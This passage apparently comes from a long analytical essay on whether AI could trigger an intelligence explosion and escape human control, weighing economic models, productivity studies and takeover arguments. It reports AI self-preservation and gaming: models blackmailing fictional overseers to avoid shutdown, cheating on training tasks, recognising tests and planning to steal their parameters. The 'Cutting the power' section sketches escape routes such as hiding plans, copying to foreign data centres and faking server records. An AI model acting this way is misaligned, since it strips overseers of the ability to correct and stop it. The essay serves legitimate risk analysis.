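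Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many copies could work on them in parallel. The argument is plausible, but people who succeed repeatedly may have better laboratories and colleagues as well as more skill. A discovery that looks overdue in hindsight may also have been one of hundreds of equally promising leads at the time, and somebody would still have had to test the rest.

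### Diminishing returns to research

Research also tends to get harder as a field advances. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which examined, among other things, Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. According to Carl Shulman's summary in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the labour needed to keep up the improvements grew 18-fold over a period in which computing per dollar improved a millionfold. The economy as a whole shows a similar pattern. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

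Adding researchers all at once also brings diminishing returns, because they duplicate one another's work. Economists often describe this with a power law:

research output = effort^λ

If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the output. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, following Bloom and colleagues, and cite some evidence that λ is above 0.5.

| λ | 18 times the effort | 1,000 times the effort | A million times the effort |
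|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 times the output | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 8.7 times | 178 times | 32,000 times |
| 1 | 18 times | 1,000 times | A million times |

The value may be higher for AI than for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication arises because the most able people become researchers first, so later recruits are less able on average. This wouldn't happen with copies of an AI model, because later copies are as able as the first.

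A fuller formula combines duplication with the rising difficulty of new ideas:

growth rate of technology = constant × S^λ × A^−β

Here S is research effort and A is the level of technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse set β at 2.4, so when technology doubles, the same effort makes it grow only about a fifth as fast. Restoring the old growth rate then takes roughly nine times as many researchers.

The formula also gives the effort needed to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. Research effort would have to jump about 22-fold at once to make progress ten times as fast, since 22^0.75 is about 10. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace, because the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise ten times as quickly. Over the decade, effort would increase just over 600-fold. No country could train that many scientists, but the increase is small compared with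 the growth in AI hardware and algorithms.

Discussing Moore's law, Shulman argues that an 18-fold increase in labour would be "trivial" if the millionfold increase in computing had gone into running artificial researchers. The podcast's host quoted growth of about 7% a year in the number of human researchers. At that rate, an 18-fold increase takes 43 years. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the number of copies of a fixed model could grow 18-fold in about 15 months.

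Shulman's figures also imply that progress could speed itself up. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold increase in labour is just over four, so computing performance doubled nearly five times for each doubling of labour. If AI systems did all the research on chips and owners could upgrade all their chips at once, one doubling of performance would let the same number of chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling would need only about 16% more effort than the last, so it would take 58% as long. Even if λ were 0.5, it would take 76% as long. Each doubling would be faster than the one before until something else ran short.

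A better chip design helps only with future chips. Shulman therefore thinks that AI software matters more, because better software can go onto every existing GPU straight away. He also accepts that any other input research needs would eventually become a bottleneck.

Genewein and colleagues describe the general problem as a race between two exponential trends, the growth in research effort from AI and the growth in the effort each further advance requires. A small difference between the two growth rates matters a great deal in the long run, but nobody can measure it reliably at the start, and both rates may change.

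### AI research as the test case

AI research should be one of the easiest fields for AI to speed up. Much of the work is programming and mathematics, the experiments run on computers, and the results can improve the AI systems doing the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Whether one would follow depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next.

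MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast AI's contribution to research is growing, measured by the number of human researchers, working remotely, it would take to replace it. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability currently falls to a tenth each year, while the computing power available for running models grows by a factor of 2.5. Together, these trends would support 25 times as many artificial researchers each year. The estimate assumes that the trends continue, that companies use a constant share of this computing power for research, and that twice as many copies do twice as much work.

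They then consider the decade after AI's total research effort matches that of humans. The table gives their yearly growth factors.

| Source of growth | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 | 5 |
| Computing power for running models | 2 | 2.5 |
| AI research effort | 5 | 25 |
| Total growth over ten years | about 10 million | about 100 trillion |

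MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the starting point might be an effective population of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, compared with about ten million human researchers. If the AI population grew 25-fold a year, it would outnumber the human researchers within a year and a half. At fivefold growth, this would take just under three years. Even in the conservative case, their formula gives more than three hundred years of technological progress in the decade.

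One estimate is that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, found by dividing growth of 2,400% a year by growth of 4%. This ratio makes the difference sound larger than it is. AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, so the difference in doubling times is roughly 80-fold.

The estimated tenfold yearly fall in running costs also looks high. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it partly with falling prices for using models, but Genewein and colleagues point out that prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. They estimate that better algorithms alone cut running costs about threefold a year. Together with 2.5-fold growth in computing power, that would increase research effort 7.5-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure might instead be too low, because they leave out improvements made after a model's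 main training and count extra copies rather than smarter ones. Either way, growth would still exceed their conservative case.

A more serious difficulty is that research needs experiments as well as thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a formula in which each added researcher finds less to do, because the remaining work is waiting for results. Under this formula, a ten-millionfold increase in effort speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even without accounting for new ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

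They still expect a century's worth of progress, for several reasons. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged, and the average across fields could still come to a century's worth. Researchers with millions of years of thinking available could choose their experiments extremely well, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. The argument from averages is the weakest of these, because a century of progress in mathematics is of limited use to someone who needs a new antibiotic, and many technologies need advances in several fields at once.

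### Whether scarce hardware stops the loop

AI researchers and their experiments would draw on the same supply of chips. If the owner of the example site gave half of its 7,000 racks to AI researchers, those racks could run about 700,000 of them. The other half would give each researcher about a third of a GPU for testing ideas. With that share, a researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person may spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

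Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, to find out whether AI could improve itself explosively through software alone, with hardware fixed. The answer depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while the hardware stays the same. If σ is 2.58, effective research effort rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, and adding even more researchers cannot raise it beyond that. If σ is zero, the extra researchers add nothing, just as extra pilots add nothing without more planes.

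Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries during those years. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, that suggests they could substitute computing power for employees.

But experiments also grew, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and researchers need to test some ideas near the size of the latest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. They estimated σ at −0.10, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, a million artificial researchers would soon run out of experiments to learn from.

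The data consist of 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. A later estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024 has 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but the gap between them is so large that there is little reason to trust the second estimate of σ.

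### A calculation of the feedback

That later estimate appears in a review of the evidence by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. In their model, it could if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

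return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of algorithms on ability > 1

Ability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first number, the return to research, is estimated at 1. This assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so a 1% increase in effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. The third number is set at 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index.

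The second number must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9%, each extra point on the index leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on. Feedback of that strength would eventually make progress about 2.4 times as fast as it would be with growth in outside inputs alone. But if those inputs stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

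The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the current feedback exceeds. That overstates the effect, because if algorithms improve faster than researchers thought, each gain in efficiency probably adds fewer points to the index. Still, we cannot tell from this calculation with any confidence which side of the threshold AI research is on.

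The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run models for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

If AI research began to accelerate, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits further progress. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming equally good at other valuable work. AI research could then speed up a great deal with much less effect on the rest of the economy.

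### What AI has added to programmers' work

The 9% estimate depends on people's own reports of how much AI helps them, which Cunningham and colleagues call hard to interpret. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview put the gain at roughly four times. Anthropic also reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though that doesn't necessarily mean they got eight times as much done.

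The most detailed evidence from a single company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it is merged into the main version.

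He and his colleagues examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. To allow for company-wide trends, they also made comparisons with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI and kept rising with experience. The company reached its target only in the tenth month. By then, it was attributing about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

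AI was writing most of the code, many times faster than a person could type it, but output had only doubled, partly because the code had to be checked. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did. When people did review the code, they increasingly approved it without comment.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, treats AI research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Technology can help by getting more AI work out of the same hardware or by reducing the share of tasks that need a person. More AI work alone eventually achieves little, because the tasks that need people limit overall progress. The paper deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so its conditions for an intelligence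 explosion are incomplete.

The software company was an unusually favourable place for AI because it paid for the tools without limiting their use and encouraged staff to experiment. He and colleagues therefore regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. There were large gains in newer collections of code but hardly any in the oldest. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of its effect remains uncertain.

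On the other hand, the study ends in April 2026, and the models have improved since then. It also measures what happened when AI took over most of the writing but people remained responsible for the result. If automated review became reliable enough to replace them, output could rise much further. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which suggests that lighter human review had not yet made obvious faults more common. The number of changes to undo still rose, because the total was much larger. Poor design decisions can take years to cause trouble, so ten months may be too short to show whether they became more common.

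## What a far more powerful mind would mean for human control

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people approved more and more code without comment, but they could still undo a change that went wrong. The argument that AI could be catastrophic concerns a system whose actions people could not undo. It has four premises:

1. A data centre could out-think any group of people.
2. It could turn that ability into power. It might break into computers and earn money online, or persuade, pay and threaten people to act for it.
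3. Its aims might differ from ours.
4. People could not then correct it or stop it.

If all four premises are true, people could lose control of their future, perhaps permanently. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about a 24% chance, which is very high for a disaster on this scale.

People might keep their power even if an AI system gained a lot of its own. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire power, meaning money, technology and anything else useful for many different goals, and asks whether people would lose control as a result. When one country grows rich, its neighbours can usually still govern themselves. People would be in more danger if the AI systems competed with them for land and electricity, or treated the off switch as an obstacle.

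### Three versions of the argument

In the post where he predicted several hundred million copies, Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems no smarter than people work together to overthrow humanity. He thinks they could succeed, because they would come to rival humanity in numbers and resources. Each copy might be as skilled as a highly paid scientist or trader, and its earnings could pay for hardware to run more copies. He compares them to a skilled population about the size of ours, living on another planet and trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

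This version of the argument depends heavily on the number of AI workers. The example site's 22 million worker-years a year equal the work of less than half a percent of the world's working-age population, and even that assumes a model's token is worth as much as a person's. That would be an enormous staff for one organisation, but it would not outnumber humanity. The argument applies better to a later world with far more chips, or to AI systems at many sites acting together.

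Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on a mind that is qualitatively better than ours. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that a strong advantage in just one or two respects might be decisive, because groups of people have often dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. They give the example of the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes them comparing a war against a superintelligence to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army.

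Better technology and planning explain only part of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox killed a great many of their opponents, and large numbers of local allies fought beside them. Those alliances still show how a small force can win by recruiting people who have their own reasons to help.

Amodei asks what a national security adviser should make of the imagined country of 50 million geniuses if it suddenly appeared. The adviser would first want to know whether it was hostile. If it simply followed orders, terrorists might hire some of its citizens, or a dictator or company might own it and use it to dominate everyone else. Even if it were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment or change the world so quickly that societies became unstable. Amodei thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the danger depends largely on whether it would and on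 who controls it. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, and calls the odds good if people act decisively and carefully.

### Whether a data centre would out-think everyone

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, rejects the argument's first step, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to create a superintelligent machine. Not knowing how to build something is weaker evidence against its arrival for AI than for a bridge or an aircraft, because developers don't design a model's abilities by hand. Training has already produced programs that prove open conjectures, and nobody could have written those programs directly. Newport's objection also doesn't apply to Karnofsky's version of the argument, which needs only human-level systems.

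In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects to the growth that many accounts of superintelligence assume, in which a system improves itself faster and faster until it is hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person. Ordinary exponential growth would often be too slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. Most models therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

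Thorstad thinks such a claim needs very strong evidence, partly because rapid growth often slows down. In a famous model from 1960, the world's population reached infinity by 2026. The real figure is about 8.3 billion. He also points out that research is getting harder, in medicine as well as in computer chips. Each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

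*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an exact condition for growth to reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose that round *n* of self-improvement takes a time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to the system's ability. Ability becomes infinite in a finite time only if:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the first round of improvement took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. But if every round took at least, say, a day, ability could not reach infinity in a finite time, however much each round added.

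A process can meet both conditions and still be slow. In one example from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the length of the nth round is proportional to 1/n^1.01, and the gain in ability is proportional to 1/n. If the first round took a year, ability would reach infinity after about a hundred years.

No real machine could complete infinitely many rounds of self-improvement, but a system would need only a large enough lead to take over. Thorstad's objection therefore matters most for predictions that a single system will far surpass all others within months. It matters much less for a data centre of expert-level copies, which might out-think any research institute without ever improving itself.

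### From intelligence to power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the argument fails because it equates intelligence with power. In an essay quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide intelligence into capability, which is roughly how well a system performs tasks, and power, which is roughly how much it can change in the world. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and they also expect controlling AI to become a larger part of people's jobs.

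Narayanan and Kapoor argue that greater capability does not automatically give an AI system more power. They believe safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation, as dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. Their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A model that became ten times better at chemistry would still need someone's permission to run a chemical plant.

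But owners may give that permission because it is profitable. Karnofsky expects owners to use AI systems in high-level business decisions, and perhaps to let the systems operate vehicles, robots and military drones. The code reviewers who stopped commenting kept their formal authority but used it less. Institutions can limit an AI system's power only if their people keep checking its work, which takes more time as the system produces more.

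Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar point about people in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Political leaders are powerful mainly because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, though many inventors like him helped Britain build an empire.

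Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is close to the one Patel criticises, but it partly avoids his criticism. It compares agents in the same environments, so Stalin would not score higher for already being in charge. Patel's example still shows how much power depends on a person's position. A new AI system would start without legal authority, so people would have to give it some, or it would have to work through someone who had it.

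Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to out-think the world. That might not be much safer, because if automated firms earned most of the world's income, they would gain power without outwitting anyone. A reader of Patel's essay objected that skills usually found in different people could be combined in one AI. It might understand physics like a great scientist and people like a successful politician, and thousands of its copies could cooperate.

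Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can far surpass people at everything that brings power. In 2025 they predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at persuading people to act against their own interests or at forecasting events such as elections. They think much of the remaining uncertainty about such events would persist however much computing power a forecaster had. *The Power of Intelligence* makes the related argument that even unlimited cognitive ability would not give unlimited skill in the world, because some things, including the behaviour of a human brain, can be predicted only up to a point.

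However, a system with many copies may not need to predict what any particular person will do. If it asked 1,000 people to rent a server for it, and each had a 0.5% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agreed would be over 99%. But about 995 people would refuse, and some of them might report it.

### Whether its aims would differ from ours

According to the Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's aims to differ from ours. They argue that a system trained to be helpful and honest may still acquire strange aims that lead to dangerous behaviour only in new situations. They expect it to have little reason to keep people around.

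Amodei thinks this outcome is possible but disputes that it is inevitable, or that theory alone shows it is probable. The usual argument is that a system trained to achieve many different goals will learn to seek power, since power helps with nearly all of them. He objects that this assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. In practice, models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they train on, and later training mostly selects among them.

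His own, less specific worry is that developers cannot reliably predict how a model will behave, that some of its odd behaviour may be persistent and destructive, and that the harm it can do grows with its abilities. A model might, for example, imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction or take a moral idea to a monstrous extreme.

He supports this with experiments at his company. When researchers told the company's model, Claude, that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its off switch. In another experiment, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, concluded that it was a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways. They solved this by telling it that cheating was welcome because it would expose faults in the tasks.

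Critics call such experiments artificial, since the researchers construct situations in which bad behaviour is the obvious choice. This is a fair criticism of the blackmail tests, which don't show how often a model would do the same in real use. It is less convincing for the cheating experiment, which used tasks from the company's real training. The fix is mixed evidence about human control, because it worked but few people would have guessed beforehand that permission to cheat would make a model behave better.

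Testing a model before release may not catch the problem. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some tests that it was being tested. A model behaved worse when researchers altered its inner workings so that it believed it was not being evaluated. A model that passes its safety tests may therefore be behaving well only because it has recognised them as tests.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can control an AI system even if its aims are wrong. They argue that this does not seem particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthrough. Banks, for instance, do not need to know that every employee is honest, because they limit what each one can do alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the claim that no breakthrough is needed "deeply wrong". The comparison with banks is weakest for a data centre full of copies of one model, because a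 bank relies on most of its staff not wanting to help a thief, while a million copies might all share the same aims.

### Many competing systems

Several companies and countries will probably have large data centres, and some people expect their AI systems to keep one another in check. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable answer to many stories about dangerous technology, but not if the AI systems all have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with one another. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of the AI systems compared with that of humanity.

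Amodei adds that AI companies train their models in similar ways, so a method that fails at one company may fail at the others. A few destructive systems might also do a lot of damage even if most were well behaved, because some attacks are easier to carry out than to defend against. For example, a virus spreads on its own, while people have to organise vaccination.

The Hugging Face case shows that copies from one company can cooperate without being asked to, but it is weak evidence of how systems from rival companies would behave. Those systems might have different aims, and each might gain more by exposing another's plans than by joining in. Competition would do most to help people keep control if developers used different training methods and people could still compare the systems' answers, and least if all the systems had aims that conflicted with ours.

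### Cutting the power

A data centre depends heavily on people. Colossus 2 needs nearly a gigawatt for its computers and more for cooling, and someone has to replace its chips when they fail. According to an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, few if any robots can repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. A reader replied that this would soon change, and suggested banning such robots so that computers would still need us to maintain them.

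According to Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the writer Gregory Stock thinks this dependence would keep people safe, because an AI would have no need to get rid of people who are so useful to it. But dependence would give people control only if they knew that something was wrong and agreed to stop working. Workers keep a power station running because somebody pays them, and they may not know or care what the electricity is for.

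Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies would switch off a powerful system, even with good reason. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue. Companies that found models planning to steal their own parameters explained the incidents away, for instance by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed. Officials at the British foreign ministry have asked the same question, and *Un-unpluggability* argues that the answer depends on the system's place in society. The owner of a research prototype would lose some time by switching it off, but people might hesitate to switch off a system that schedules hospitals and balances the electricity grid, even with good reason, because doing so could lead to deaths.

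They would also have to act before the system could run elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable system to hide its plans until it has escaped, perhaps to a data centre in another country or, as smaller copies, to stolen computers. Karnofsky imagines AI systems using human allies to buy property and servers, which would legally belong to people, or faking the records of a company's own servers so that the servers appear to be doing normal work.

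Judging by the worked example, a hidden base would need little hardware. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive. A hundred racks would draw 13.5 megawatts, about a seventieth of the power of Colossus 2, and by the earlier estimate could do roughly 300,000 worker-years of work a year. Such a base would be a substantial organisation, but far too small to fight the world on its own. It would also need buildings, electricity and a steady supply of parts, all of which leave records.

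The claim that a dangerous system would hide is hard to test, because a safe system would also show no warning signs. But the claim assumes that the system becomes good at hiding before it first tries anything suspicious. So far, models have often been caught, as the cheating and blackmail experiments show, and less capable systems will probably keep getting caught. People will probably get some warnings, then, while they can still cut the power. Karnofsky expects warnings too, but compares them to the signs before a revolution, when people can go from waiting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

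A shutdown is most likely to work early on, when few people depend on the system and all its copies are in known places. But the evidence of danger is also weakest then, and the owner has the most to gain by continuing. Agreeing in advance what evidence would lead to a shutdown and who could order it would make the decision somewhat easier.

### Power for whoever owns the hardware

A system that obeys perfectly would still be dangerous if its user wanted to do harm. Amodei separates two kinds of misuse, which need very different amounts of hardware. To cause destruction, a terrorist might need only one instance that could explain how to make a biological weapon. At present, the few people with the skill to make such a weapon rarely want to, and most of those who want to lack the skill, which a single rented instance could give them.

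Seizing power would require a large part of a data centre's computing capacity. An owner could use millions of instances to read a country's private messages, tailor propaganda to each citizen, direct armed drones and plan strategy. Amodei points out that dictators currently need many people to carry out their orders, and some refuse. AI systems might carry out orders that people would refuse. In democracies too, safeguards against the misuse of the army and intelligence services depend partly on many people having to cooperate.

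He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and extensive surveillance. Next he lists democracies with leading AI industries, then other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, including by implication his own. A company lacks a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but it controls the hardware and may talk to hundreds of millions of users. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military equipment and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

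Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter an owner from using AI to conquer other countries, because AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A takeover through surveillance and propaganda might also never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense. Both scenarios are speculative, and governments would probably strengthen their defences as the threat grew. A balance between rival powers would not necessarily protect their citizens, since each government could still use its own systems to repress them.

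*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will increasingly take power from its owners instead of giving it to them. An owner who let a system make every decision because it decided better might still legally own the data centre but have little power over what the system did. If this is right, nobody could win a race to build superintelligence, but a government that expected to keep control might still see a large advantage in building it first.

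### What hardware limits could catch

If superhuman ability needs a gigawatt site, governments can find the places where it could arise. Epoch AI already tracks such sites from public evidence, and all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would fill only about 18 of them.

The technical governance team at Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted treaties that would limit such hardware. One draft would require governments to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is less than a tenth of what one example rack has. The limit would therefore cover a single rack as well as a gigawatt site, but the rack would be much harder to find because it draws about as much power as a hundred American homes and fits in an ordinary building. Inspectors would have to track the chips from the factory instead of looking for large buildings.

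A limit on chips would affect the three versions of the argument differently. Karnofsky's version depends on the number of AI copies, which the limit would reduce. Owners would also have fewer copies to use in seizing power. The limit would protect less against the mind that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which might be dangerous on a small amount of hardware.

Amodei prefers to restrict who can buy the hardware. He calls chips and the machines that make them the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and wants democracies to stop selling them to China while continuing to build AI themselves. His company would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, though that does not make the argument wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* likewise argues that the West should stay in control of the technology, and warns against slowing Western defences while adversaries improve their attacks. A treaty would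 avoid that problem only if rivals accepted the same limits and could check one another's compliance.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that both benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, so policy should focus on that stage and on making society resilient. This approach would be better suited than hardware limits to a world where capable systems run on hardware that anyone can buy, but less suited to one where a system could do irreversible harm before its owner officially deployed it.

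If Byrnes is right that a mature design could run on one gaming card, a register of large clusters would not reveal who was running it, though it might still reveal who was training it. At a third of its peak rate, one example rack would need more than 300 years for the training run that the whole site finishes in about 17 days. Limits on large sites could therefore delay new models of that kind, but they would not stop people from running a finished model that had already leaked.

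The delay would shrink as algorithms improved. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model kept falling threefold a year, then after a little over five years one rack could train such a model in a year. Limits on hardware would also slow that progress, because researchers need computing power for experiments, but they probably would not stop it. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Governments would find such research much harder to monitor than a data centre that draws a gigawatt.
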